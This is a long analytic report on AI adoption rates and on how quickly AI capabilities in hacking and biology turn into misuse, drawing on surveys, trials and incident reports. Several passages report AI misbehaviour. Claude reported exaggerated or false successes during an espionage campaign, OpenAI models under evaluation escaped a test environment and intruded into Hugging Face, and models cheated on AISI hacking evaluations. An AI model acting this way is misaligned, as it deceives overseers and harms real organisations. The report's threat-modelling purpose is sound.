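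Surveys of workers give higher figures, and several also measure how much people use AI. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports Gallup's third-quarter results for 2026. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) summarises a national tracker that estimates hours. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* covers profits.

| Measure | Date | Result |
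|---|---|---|
| US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks (Census Bureau) | October 2026 | 24.6% |
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year (Gallup) | Third quarter of 2026 | 53% |
| US employees who use it daily (Gallup) | Third quarter of 2026 | 16% |
| US workers who use generative AI for their jobs (Nordqvist) | May 2026 | 45.2% |
| Share of all US working hours spent using it (Nordqvist) | May 2026 | 6.3% |
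| Working time saved (Nordqvist) | May 2026 | 2.2% |
| Companies reporting any effect on operating profit (McKinsey) | August 2026 | 37%, no higher than before |
| US businesses reporting that AI changed their employment (Tabarrok) | Winter 2025–26 | 4.3%, split almost evenly between more and fewer staff |

On the tracker's figures, an hour spent with AI saves about 21 minutes (2.2 ÷ 6.3 of an hour). Even if workers used all of that time productively, output would rise by only about 2%. The true saving could be smaller or larger, because METR's first trial showed that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them.

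*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

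Customers are spending far more on AI each year, although most firms say it has not yet changed their results. The leading AI developers' combined revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025. Anthropic's grew faster, from $1 billion to between $9 billion and $10 billion, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in the podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026).

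### The argument that organisations set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. "Normal" doesn't mean unimportant here. Their argument, including points from the follow-up *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), has five steps:

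1. New AI methods affect the economy only after developers turn them into products, people choose to use those products, and organisations, laws and habits change to suit them.
2. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when developers create it.
3. Each stage has its own speed limit. The later limits depend on how quickly people learn, firms reorganise and governments change rules.
4. These limits lie outside the technology, so a better model does not remove them.
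5. The large economic effects will therefore be slow, even if AI abilities improve quickly.

Almost everyone accepts the first two steps. The dispute is mostly about the fourth.

The best evidence for the argument comes from cases where people had access to a capability but didn't use it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the consequences of not modernising it are obvious.

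Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the usual evidence of rapid adoption. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* cites ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users in about two months. They reply that the next 100 million took about a year, and that two months is too short for people to change how they work. They also point out that most American doctors in one survey used AI, but that this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

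But low use alone does not show what causes it. Doctors may avoid asking for a second opinion because their habits are slow to change, or because they have tried it and found the answers unhelpful. Some barriers can also disappear overnight. When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT began choosing the mode automatically, and use of thinking models rose dramatically without users having to learn anything. Although this took one software update, Narayanan and Kapoor fairly count it as part of the hard work of building products.

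In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI abilities to keep improving quickly but still think human and organisational change will set the pace of adoption. Their example is drug development, where AI may speed up discovery while clinical trials continue to take years. They add that institutions can remove such bottlenecks, for instance by finding faster ways to test drugs.

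They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily checked answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. In one of their experiments, frontier agents wrote research papers, and expert reviewers rejected every paper. This supports the view that missing capability slows adoption, because a laboratory that declines to use such an agent as a researcher is not being slow to adapt.

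### The argument that the models aren't good enough

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls slow diffusion "cope", meaning a comforting excuse. Patel, a podcaster, reasons from how firms treat people:

1. Firms hire people all the time, although it is hard to tell good candidates from bad ones and a bad hire is expensive. Skilled immigrants fit into a new economy quickly.
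2. A system with a good employee's abilities would be easier to take on. It could read a company's files in minutes, and a firm could copy one that had already proved itself.
3. If such systems existed, firms would therefore spend trillions of dollars a year on them.
4. AI developers' revenue is about four orders of magnitude too small.
5. So today's models lack abilities that most jobs need.

Patel thinks the main missing ability is learning on the job. He has tried for years to use language models for tasks such as picking the best clips from a transcript. He rates their work seven out of ten, but he can't coach a model over several months as he would a new employee. He also describes a biologist who spends part of her time judging whether a dot on a slide is a certain kind of cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel thought the reply missed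 the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and nobody will pay for a separate training project for every small task.

Developers' spending gives Patel some support. They pay for practice environments that teach models to use particular programs, such as web browsers and Excel, and he argues that this would be pointless if models were about to learn such things for themselves. He concedes that it could still be efficient to teach a common skill once instead of in every office. But that doesn't help with knowledge that only one company has.

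The comparison with hiring has a weakness. Hiring a person is easy partly because offices, contracts, employment law and insurance developed around people. A hospital knows who is responsible when a doctor makes a mistake, but it may not know who is responsible when an equally skilled AI system makes one. A new employee therefore benefits from many earlier organisational changes that have yet to be made for AI systems.

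Amodei answers Patel more directly in their interview. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the same product for every customer, yet individual programmers and start-ups adopt it many months before large companies do. At a large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve the product, managers have to justify the spending, and someone has to plan the rollout to thousands of programmers. These delays can't be due to what the model is unable to do, since other firms are already using it. Amodei has a product to sell, but his account is plausible and doesn't flatter his customers. He puts the delay at months rather than decades.

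Patel accepts that diffusion causes a slight slowdown, and Amodei agrees that models do not yet match people across all work. They disagree about how much of the gap between present and possible use comes from slow diffusion and how much from missing capability.

### What revenue can and cannot show

In his fourth step, Patel compares revenue with wages. He puts the world's wages at more than $50 trillion a year, about 5,000 times Anthropic's annualised revenue at the start of 2026. The gap is smaller if the revenue of all developers is counted.

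A small total is weak evidence of missing ability when it is growing this fast. If revenue kept growing 4.8-fold a year, it would close a 5,000-fold gap in about five and a half years:

ln(5,000) ÷ ln(4.8) = 8.52 ÷ 1.57 = 5.4

That is unlikely to happen. Amodei himself expects Anthropic's growth to slow, and firms would not pay as much for AI as they pay all their staff. But the calculation shows that even a very useful product would have small revenue in its first few years. Patel himself expects revenue to grow rapidly, reaching hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, while much office work is still beyond the models.

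The same growth counts against the view that organisations can absorb AI only over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that spending is only the start of adoption, and that what matters is how firms use what they buy. The figures on profits and employment support this reply. Spending can also grow quickly if a small group, such as programmers, uses AI heavily while most people use it very little.

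### Observations that would separate the two

Suppose models can do a share *A* of a firm's work well enough, and the firm is organised to hand over a share *O*. Then:

AI's share of the work = the smaller of *A* and *O*

If AI does 6% of the work, either *A* or *O* could be the limit. We can tell which when a new model doubles *A*. If *A* was the limit and *O* is well above it, use can rise towards 12% within weeks, with no change in the workplace. If *O* was the limit, use stays at about 6% until the firm reorganises. In that case, use should also keep rising for years after developers stop improving their models, just as factories kept finding better ways to use electric motors.

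Programming has come closest to this test. Between METR's two trials in 2025, experienced programmers went from being slowed down by AI to being reluctant to work without it. Their projects had changed little, but the tools had improved a lot. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and rose by a few billion more in January alone, which is too fast for large companies to have reorganised much. Both cases suggest that lack of capability had been the main thing slowing the adoption of programming tools. Neither is a clean test, because new models arrive together with better products and more publicity.

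Epoch AI's trials on its own work also support Patel. Epoch's staff study AI for a living and partly automated chart-making once a model could do it, so they probably didn't reject the rest of the models' work out of reluctance to adopt AI.

National statistics are less useful for this purpose. The Census figures by firm size that Willison reports are averages of six surveys, or about twelve weeks, which would blur any jump after a new release. They are also little help in judging which firms adopt faster, because a firm counts as a user if anyone there has used AI. If each employee independently had a 5% chance of using it, a firm of four would count 19% of the time and a firm of 250 practically always. The higher rate among firms with at least 250 employees (40.7%, compared with 21% to 24% for those with fewer than 50) is therefore only weak evidence against Amodei.

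Gallup found that in late 2025, 66% of US employees whose jobs could be done remotely used AI at work, compared with 32% of other employees. Much of this gap probably reflects what the models can do, since chatbots are little help with physical work such as bricklaying.

A better experiment would give randomly chosen teams in the same company a stronger model and leave their procedures alone. A sudden rise in the work they hand over to the model would support Patel, and no change would support Narayanan and Kapoor. Models that learn on the job would provide a larger test. Amodei sees a good chance of such models arriving within a year or two, while Patel expects it to take five to ten years for them to learn as well as humans do. If firms then adopt them at once without reorganising, the fourth step of the normal-technology argument is wrong for office work.

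The cause of slow adoption currently appears to differ by type of work. Missing ability explains most of the low use in open-ended office work. In programming, models can already do a great deal, so the remaining delays at large companies are increasingly organisational. In medicine and transport, even a very capable system cannot be deployed until trials are complete, permits are granted and somebody accepts responsibility for it.

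### Which brakes bind which users

Liability, procurement, retraining and regulation mainly slow lawful organisations. Missing ability slows everyone. The grades below are rough judgements.

| Brake | Lawful company | Small criminal group | Armed forces | AI developer using its own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for mistakes | Strong | Weak | Weak to moderate | Moderate |
| Procurement and security approval | Months at a large company | None | Often years | Little |
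| Retraining and reorganising | Strong | Little | Strong | Little, because staff know the tools |
| Regulation and licences | Strong in medicine and transport | Ignored | Governments can grant exemptions | Few apply before release |
| Missing ability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it has newer models |

A threat modeller who sees that few companies use AI for some task needs to know why. If companies have tried the models and found that they don't work, criminals will probably fail too, unless they can make many more attempts. If lawyers or regulators are holding companies back, slow adoption does not protect against misuse.

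Criminals also face some obstacles to adopting AI. They can't openly recruit experts, AI developers can close their accounts, and a new method may expose them to the police. A gang with a profitable routine may also see no reason to change it.

AI developers face the fewest obstacles to adopting AI, because their staff can use a model before release and alter it when it doesn't suit the work. Amodei told Patel that some of Anthropic's engineers no longer wrote any code. He estimated that coding models made the company's work 15% to 20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. Patel answered that people often feel more productive than they are, and that rival developers kept overtaking one another, which would be odd if the best coding model gave its owner a large advantage. Amodei replied that a 5% effect had been too small to notice and that the advantage was now growing. If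 he is right, the earliest large effects of AI may occur inside the companies that make it, where they would barely show up in business surveys.

### Armed forces and terrorist groups

States can exempt themselves from many rules, but their armed forces are among the hardest organisations to change. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains the differences between them with his adoption-capacity theory, in which the spread of a military innovation depends on two factors. The first is financial intensity, the money the innovation takes, which is lower when the technology also has civilian uses. The second is organisational capital, an organisation's capacity to change how it recruits, trains and fights. Horowitz judges this capacity by how much an organisation experiments, how broadly it defines its main task, and how long it has gone without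 a major upheaval. Old organisations with a narrow idea of their purpose tend to find change hardest.

Innovations that need a lot of money but little reorganisation favour rich states, while those that need the reverse favour flexible newcomers. Aircraft carriers need a lot of both money and reorganisation. Britain built the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but only a few navies have learned to fight major battles with carriers, because doing so requires training pilots, deck crews and commanders to work together in a new way.

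Suicide bombing, another of Horowitz's cases, costs very little but requires a group to change how it recruits and plans. Hamas, founded in 1987, began using it in 1993. Fatah, almost three decades older, followed only in the early 2000s. Horowitz found that a group's organisation and its links to earlier adopters helped explain which groups took up the method. Some groups may also have avoided it because their supporters would have objected. Organisational capital is hard to measure in advance, and an analyst who infers a lack of it from slow adoption cannot then use that lack to explain the slow adoption.

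The theory implies that organisations will adopt AI faster for some uses than for others. Renting a model or downloading an open-weight one costs little, so money should not hold back many users. A propaganda office can add a model to its existing work with almost no reorganisation, but an army that lets AI plan operations has to change its training, chain of command and rules about who may order an attack. In a 2018 article on AI and the balance of power, Horowitz argued that military AI would spread faster if it stayed close to commercial technology. Small hacking units already work with software and experiment constantly, so they should adopt AI well before the rest of a military does.

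Research describes terrorist groups as mostly conservative users of technology. In a 2001 article, *Technology Acquisition by Terrorist Groups*, Brian Jackson of RAND drew on studies of companies and distinguished between obtaining a technology and learning to use it well, which takes practice and knowledge that is hard to write down. Audrey Kurth Cronin's *Power to the People* (2019) argues that the technologies that spread among violent groups have usually been cheap, easy to obtain and simple to use, and seldom the most advanced. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, and within two decades Irish republicans were using it to bomb London.

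The delay can be much shorter for a consumer product. Ready-to-fly camera drones became popular around 2013. By early 2017 the Islamic State was regularly using drones to drop small bombs on Iraqi forces, as Don Rassler describes in *The Islamic State and Drones* (2018). The group bought drones and parts already on sale and added a way to release the bombs. It also held territory, where its members could practise and keep records, so a group in hiding might take longer than four years.

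A chatbot meets Cronin's conditions better than dynamite did, and it can tell people how to use it. Models could therefore shorten the learning Jackson describes, at least for work that people do entirely on a computer. Where success depends on practice with physical materials, a group still needs time, space and skilled people, however quickly it adopts the model.

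## From test results to misuse in cyberattack and biology

A hacker can do everything on a computer, while someone making a biological weapon has to handle living material. AI systems have produced alarming test results in both fields. In hacking, misuse followed some of these results within months and came before other results. In biology, a model outscored most expert virologists on a written test in April 2025, but no publicly known biological attack since then has involved meaningful help from AI.

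### From finding flaws to using them

Attackers break into computers with exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. The most valuable exploits use a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about and so haven't fixed.

In November 2024 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found such a flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers. Google believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable flaw of this kind in widely used software. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day Google reported it, before the faulty code reached an official release. In July 2025 Google said Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw that attackers already knew about and were about to use.

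Attackers were also using AI by then, mostly with well-known methods. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from them. In November it described an espionage campaign that it had detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions. Claude also reported successes that were exaggerated or false, including login details that didn't work. Some outside researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing too little technical evidence for others to check the account.

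*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's later analysis of the campaign, found that the spies' techniques were unremarkable. They used 30 from a standard catalogue, about as many as dozens of users whom Anthropic rated medium risk. They differed from those users in their harness, which connected Claude to ordinary security-testing tools and let it carry out one stage of an attack after another. A test of the model with a plain harness would have missed much of this capability.

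In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had an AI-built exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and that it had stopped them before the exploit did any harm. According to the newsletter Edge Briefing AI, Google called this the first documented case of its kind and said the group had planned to use the exploit on a mass scale.

The lag from public demonstration to known criminal possession is 18 months if measured from Big Sleep, but four if measured from a January 2026 experiment by the security researcher Sean Heelan. Heelan's experiment is the closer match because his agents, built on GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, wrote working exploits for an unknown flaw in a small JavaScript engine. Big Sleep demonstrated finding a flaw, which is a different skill from building an exploit for it.

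On 11 July 2026 an intruder ran malicious code on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, then collected login details and moved through its network. Ten days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a group of its own models, which it had been evaluating. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber defence, adds that a model had found new flaws and escaped from its test environment. The intrusion was an accident rather than misuse, but it showed that AI could break into a working company as well as a simulated one. Booz Allen also mentions reports that suspected Chinese attackers had used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August.

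### What 832 banned accounts show

Guru and colleagues also studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the user seemed to be, how much Claude contributed and how much harm could result. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

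Most of these users wanted help with preparation. Of the 832 users, 560 worked on malicious software, while only 54 used Claude to move between machines inside a network they had entered. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56, compared with 47 for the whole group. In the second half of the year, requests shifted slightly from building tools and writing phishing messages towards exploring networks and extracting data.

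Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. This suggests that AI can do some of the work that used to require an expert, though the score measures how worrying an account is, not whether its attacks succeeded.

Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. A hypothetical example shows how much detection would have to improve to explain all of it. Suppose 1,000 malicious users were active in each half of the year, 400 of them higher-risk, and Anthropic always caught 40% of the low-risk ones. If it caught 30% of the higher-risk users in the first half, they would make up 33% of its bans. To reach 56% in the second half without any change in behaviour, it would have to catch 76% of them. It is possible that detection improved two and a half times in six months for higher-risk users alone, but that would be a large improvement,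 so some of the rise is probably real.

The sample is also limited to banned accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to classify the techniques, and Anthropic cannot see people who use other companies' models or run an open-weight model themselves. The study therefore shows what some attackers did with Claude, but not how common AI-assisted hacking is.

### Turning published fixes into attacks

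Attackers can study a fix to find the flaw it corrects, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it, but this used to take skill and time. Of 25 such flaws that the security company Mandiant examined in 2020, 16 took a month or more to exploit.

In June 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model built working exploits for eight of the fixed flaws on its own. Anthropic notes that real attackers also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But writing the exploit had been the step most limited by a shortage of experts.

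The open-weight model GLM-5.3 could do similar work by the end of August. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), published in October, describes an Epoch AI experiment in which the model successfully attacked six Firefox releases. The attacker could read files on a user's computer if the user just opened a web page. The team allowed up to 48 hours for each attempt, and the fastest success took 12 hours. No company that hosted the model blocked the work.

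The cost of about $1,000 per release excludes preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, or roughly $17,000 for each release it defeated. An attacker would also have to pay for preparation, but only once, and could spread that cost over many later attacks. The attacks on the most recent releases also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, so later attempts should be harder. The team spent a similar amount on attacking Google's Chrome, without success.

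In this case, the public demonstration came 63 days after outsiders got access to the model. Anyone with the hardware could download GLM-5.3 from 28 August, and Epoch AI published its result on 30 October. Defenders who waited for the demonstration would have started work two months after attackers could get the model.

A more serious incident came that same month. Researchers using GPT-5.6 Sol had found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language that runs much of the web, and its maintainers planned to distribute a fix before announcing them. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *The Hackening* that the news got out more than six hours early. One software supplier had heard from a researcher that something was coming and found the same flaw independently that night. A hint that a flaw exists may now be enough for others to find it, which would make it much harder to keep a fix secret until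 everyone is ready.

The fixes came out on 21 October, and several large websites restricted access while they installed them. Many people expected mass exploitation. On 26 October SC Media UK reported that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but there were still no reports of mass exploitation. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* that some experts were already calling the month "Black October".

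Those five days don't prove that the warning was false. Website owners may have installed the fixes in time because of it, and a careful attacker who got in would have kept quiet. The PHP case does show that a capable model and a known flaw don't automatically lead to disaster, at least when defenders act within hours.

### When attacks began to rise

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) changed its assessment quickly in the autumn of 2026. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that attacks had not risen comparably. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agency warned on 3 November of a coming unprecedented rise in attacks, although experts still had not seen exploitation increase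 in line with the number of flaws.

Three weeks later the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attackers combined freely available hacking frameworks, which security professionals had built to test their clients' defences, with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

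Both statements can be true, because total exploitation and AI-assisted attacks are different measures. But if the later statement is right, the rise had begun around the time of the first report, and the agency took about two months to recognise it.

The NCSC's account also suggests that AI's first widespread effect on hacking came from making old methods cheaper and faster. Benchmarks of the most advanced hacking skills are a poor guide to the timing of this effect. A better guide is when a model that can carry out ordinary attacks becomes cheap and hard to shut off. For most attackers, that means an open-weight model with a ready-made harness.

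### Simulated networks

Britain's AISI tests models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. Two of them date from before the summer of 2026: The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended company network, and Cooling Tower, an industrial site. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) described a third, a better protected company network whose builders had not deliberately included a way to break in.

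Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives the results for the first two ranges, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives those for the third.

| Range | Model | Completed runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
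| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The first version of Mythos Preview failed the Cooling Tower range in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Its results were still improving at the largest computing budget AISI tried, and a later version of the model succeeded three times. An early failure on a range is therefore weak evidence that a capability is far away.

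AI hacking ability improved very fast during 2026. In July Epoch AI described GPT-5.6 Sol as one of two models far above the previous trend. By December its two successors succeeded every time where it failed every time. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI regards such gains as largely a by-product of general improvement in programming and autonomous work. If so, a developer can't easily avoid them by choosing not to train a model for hacking.

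On the Zero Energy range, the models had to obtain an administrator's credentials in the research part of a fictional company's network. *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Without being told how to proceed, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

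Some conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' built-in protections, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems sooner than AISI intended. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's premises, whereas most organisations now use cloud services. The result may also be too low in other respects, because AISI thinks the models could do better with a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a skilled attacker.

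The most important difference is that nobody was defending the network. In July AISI said its ranges were limited by having no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalties for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automatic protection on its machines, but still no security team to investigate alerts.

How much a team would change the result depends on how soon it notices. Suppose that in each hour of an attack defenders have the same chance *h* of spotting the intruder and shutting it out. An attack that takes *t* hours then succeeds with probability:

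chance of finishing = (1 − h)^t

| Chance of being stopped in each hour | GPT-6.2 Astra (15.4 hours) | GPT-6 Astra (42.6 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 86% | 65% |
| 5% | 45% | 11% |
| 20% | 3% | Less than 0.01% |

The two models look equally dependable on an undefended range, but against even moderately alert defenders the faster one would be several times as likely to finish. An attacker with many possible targets might still accept a 3% chance, since at $168 a run each break-in would cost no more than about $5,200. That chance would be too low for an attacker who needed to enter a particular network without alerting its owner.

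AISI's results provide no estimate of *h*, and real organisations differ greatly. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes a US exercise in which government hackers attacked two organisations with permission and gained a first foothold in both. The water facility quickly isolated them, but the government organisation received alerts and did not act on them. A range without defenders would have been a fairly realistic test for the government organisation.

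Models may also complete a range by a route that wouldn't exist outside it. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. But tests are also less separate from real systems than they used to be. According to Martin's September article, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed login details.

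### What tests and trials show in biology

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting, Medeiros and colleagues published in April 2025, contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology labs. Many include a picture, such as a photograph of an experiment that has gone wrong. Expert virologists wrote the questions to be hard to answer with a search engine. For each question, the test-taker has to identify every correct statement in a list.

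Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on laboratory troubleshooting questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. The result was alarming because troubleshooting was thought to be the part of laboratory work that people learn only from experience.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to develop biological weapons. The companies did this before finding out whether the test scores carried over to laboratory work.

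The usual measure of such help is uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with the other resources they have. The largest published test of uplift in a real laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of standard laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest to use only the internet.

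Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core set of tasks: four with AI (5.2% of that group) and five without (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, the easiest task to interpret, compared with 55% of the others.

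This trial is good evidence against a very large effect, but it had little statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that really exists. With so few people succeeding in either group, the usual formula gives these approximate figures:

| True success rate with AI | Increase over 6.6% | Chance that a trial of this size would find it |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | Twofold | 28% |
| 22% | More than threefold | 80% |

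A trial like this would usually fail to detect a doubling of the success rate. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so AI could have nearly doubled the rate. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. They also found signs that people with AI got further through the tasks they didn't finish.

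The models in the trial are now old, and AI agents have since become much better at freelance projects. Newer models may not have improved as much at tutoring people in the laboratory, but this progress still makes the trial a poor estimate of what they can do. The participants may also have become better at using AI.

The trial also did not test how much AI helps experts. A trained biologist may gain less than a novice, because they have less to learn, or may gain more, because they can already carry out procedures and so can act on good advice at once. Only a trial with trained people could settle this, and it would need a harder task, since experts would complete the novices' tasks without help.

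### How much hands-on skill still protects

Trials without laboratory work have found much more uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also from February 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who had AI models were 4.2 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores. AISI had reported in December 2025 that novices with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure.

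AI models from 2025 helped untrained people a great deal with answering questions and writing plans, but much less with doing laboratory work. Researchers disagree about how long that difference will last.

Those who think hands-on skill and good teamwork are strong barriers, because a chatbot can't supply them, point to the history of weapons programmes. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that people pass it on by working together and can't easily write it down. She found that even programmes with money, materials and trained scientists often failed because they organised that work badly. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had all three in the early 1990s, but its attempts at biological attack are not known to have made anyone seriously ill, although its chemical weapons killed people.

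Brent and McKelvey argue the opposite in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025). They claim that people can put much supposedly tacit knowledge into words and that AI models already do so. They point to people who carried out demanding technical work without formal training, including a Norwegian terrorist who made explosives in 2011. These cases show that untrained people can succeed at such work, but not how often they do, because failed attempts are much less likely to become known.

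The disagreement is about why novices fail. If they fail because they don't recognise a mistake or don't know what to try next, a model that can diagnose the problem from a photograph should help, and the Virology Capabilities Test is relevant. If they fail because they are clumsy and contaminate their samples, they need practice. The laboratory trial slightly favours the second explanation for models of mid-2025, since the AI group had a source of good answers and still rarely finished. But the group also showed signs of getting further on the tasks it didn't finish, as one would expect if the first explanation were also partly true.

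The need for hands-on skill is not an absolute barrier, since five novices completed the core tasks without any AI. But they had a working laboratory, safe materials and a legitimate reason to be there, and the tasks fell well short of making a weapon, so the figure can't be used as a success rate for terrorists. Other people already have the skill. US investigators concluded that a scientist who worked on anthrax for the army sent the 2001 letters containing it, which killed five people.

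### Why the two fields moved at different speeds

Five differences between the fields probably explain most of the contrast.

| Condition | Cyberattack | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a failed attempt | Often a few dollars or hours of computing | Weeks of work, and new materials |
| Feedback | Usually immediate, since an exploit works or it doesn't | Slow, and hard to interpret |
| Materials | A computer and an internet connection | A laboratory and supplies, some of which sellers control |
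| Skill that AI can't exercise itself | Little | A great deal |
| People willing to try | Thousands | Very few |

The first two conditions work together. A failed exploit crashes within seconds, and the model can use the error message to improve its next try. Epoch AI's agent did this for up to two days at a time, and an attacker with a private copy of the software can do it without alerting anyone. In biology, a three-week experiment allows about 17 attempts a year. When one fails, a novice may not know which step went wrong, so the next attempt may be no better.

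In hacking, the model can also do the work itself. A person had to make only a few decisions in the 2025 espionage campaign, and none during a run on Zero Energy. In biology, the model can give advice, but a person has to carry it out. The outcome therefore depends on whichever is weaker, the model's advice or the person's ability to follow it, as it did when members of the public used chatbots for medical problems.

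This applies only to the physical part of biology. Designing proteins, for example, is done on a computer, and tools for it can spread as quickly as other software. In October 2026 AISI reported that excluding dangerous data when training open-weight protein models is an effective safeguard, but that further training may undo it.

The number of people willing to try may matter as much as all the other factors, because each additional person is like another retry. If each person independently has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 832 people, the number of banned accounts in Anthropic's sample, would almost certainly succeed, while a group of five would have about a 5% chance of producing a success. Attackers therefore tend to misuse a new hacking ability soon after it becomes available, even if most of them are incompetent. In biology, a capability could be available for years before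 anyone both wanted to use it and managed to.

This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on there being few such people, and nothing about AI guarantees that. The harm from one success could also be far greater, so a threat modeller can't rank the two fields by lag alone.

### Misuse that nobody sees

Criminals and spies try to hide what they do, and a victim who finds malicious software usually can't tell whether AI helped to write it. Even for AI-assisted fraud, which is well documented, Bengio and colleagues find little systematic data on how common it is.

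The first reported misuse is probably not the first misuse, so the time from a demonstration to that report is an upper bound on the time to first misuse, provided that the report is correct and the demonstration was of the same ability. It does not show when misuse became common.

| Start | End | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep finds an unknown flaw, November 2024 | Google reports criminals with an AI-built exploit, May 2026 | 18 months |
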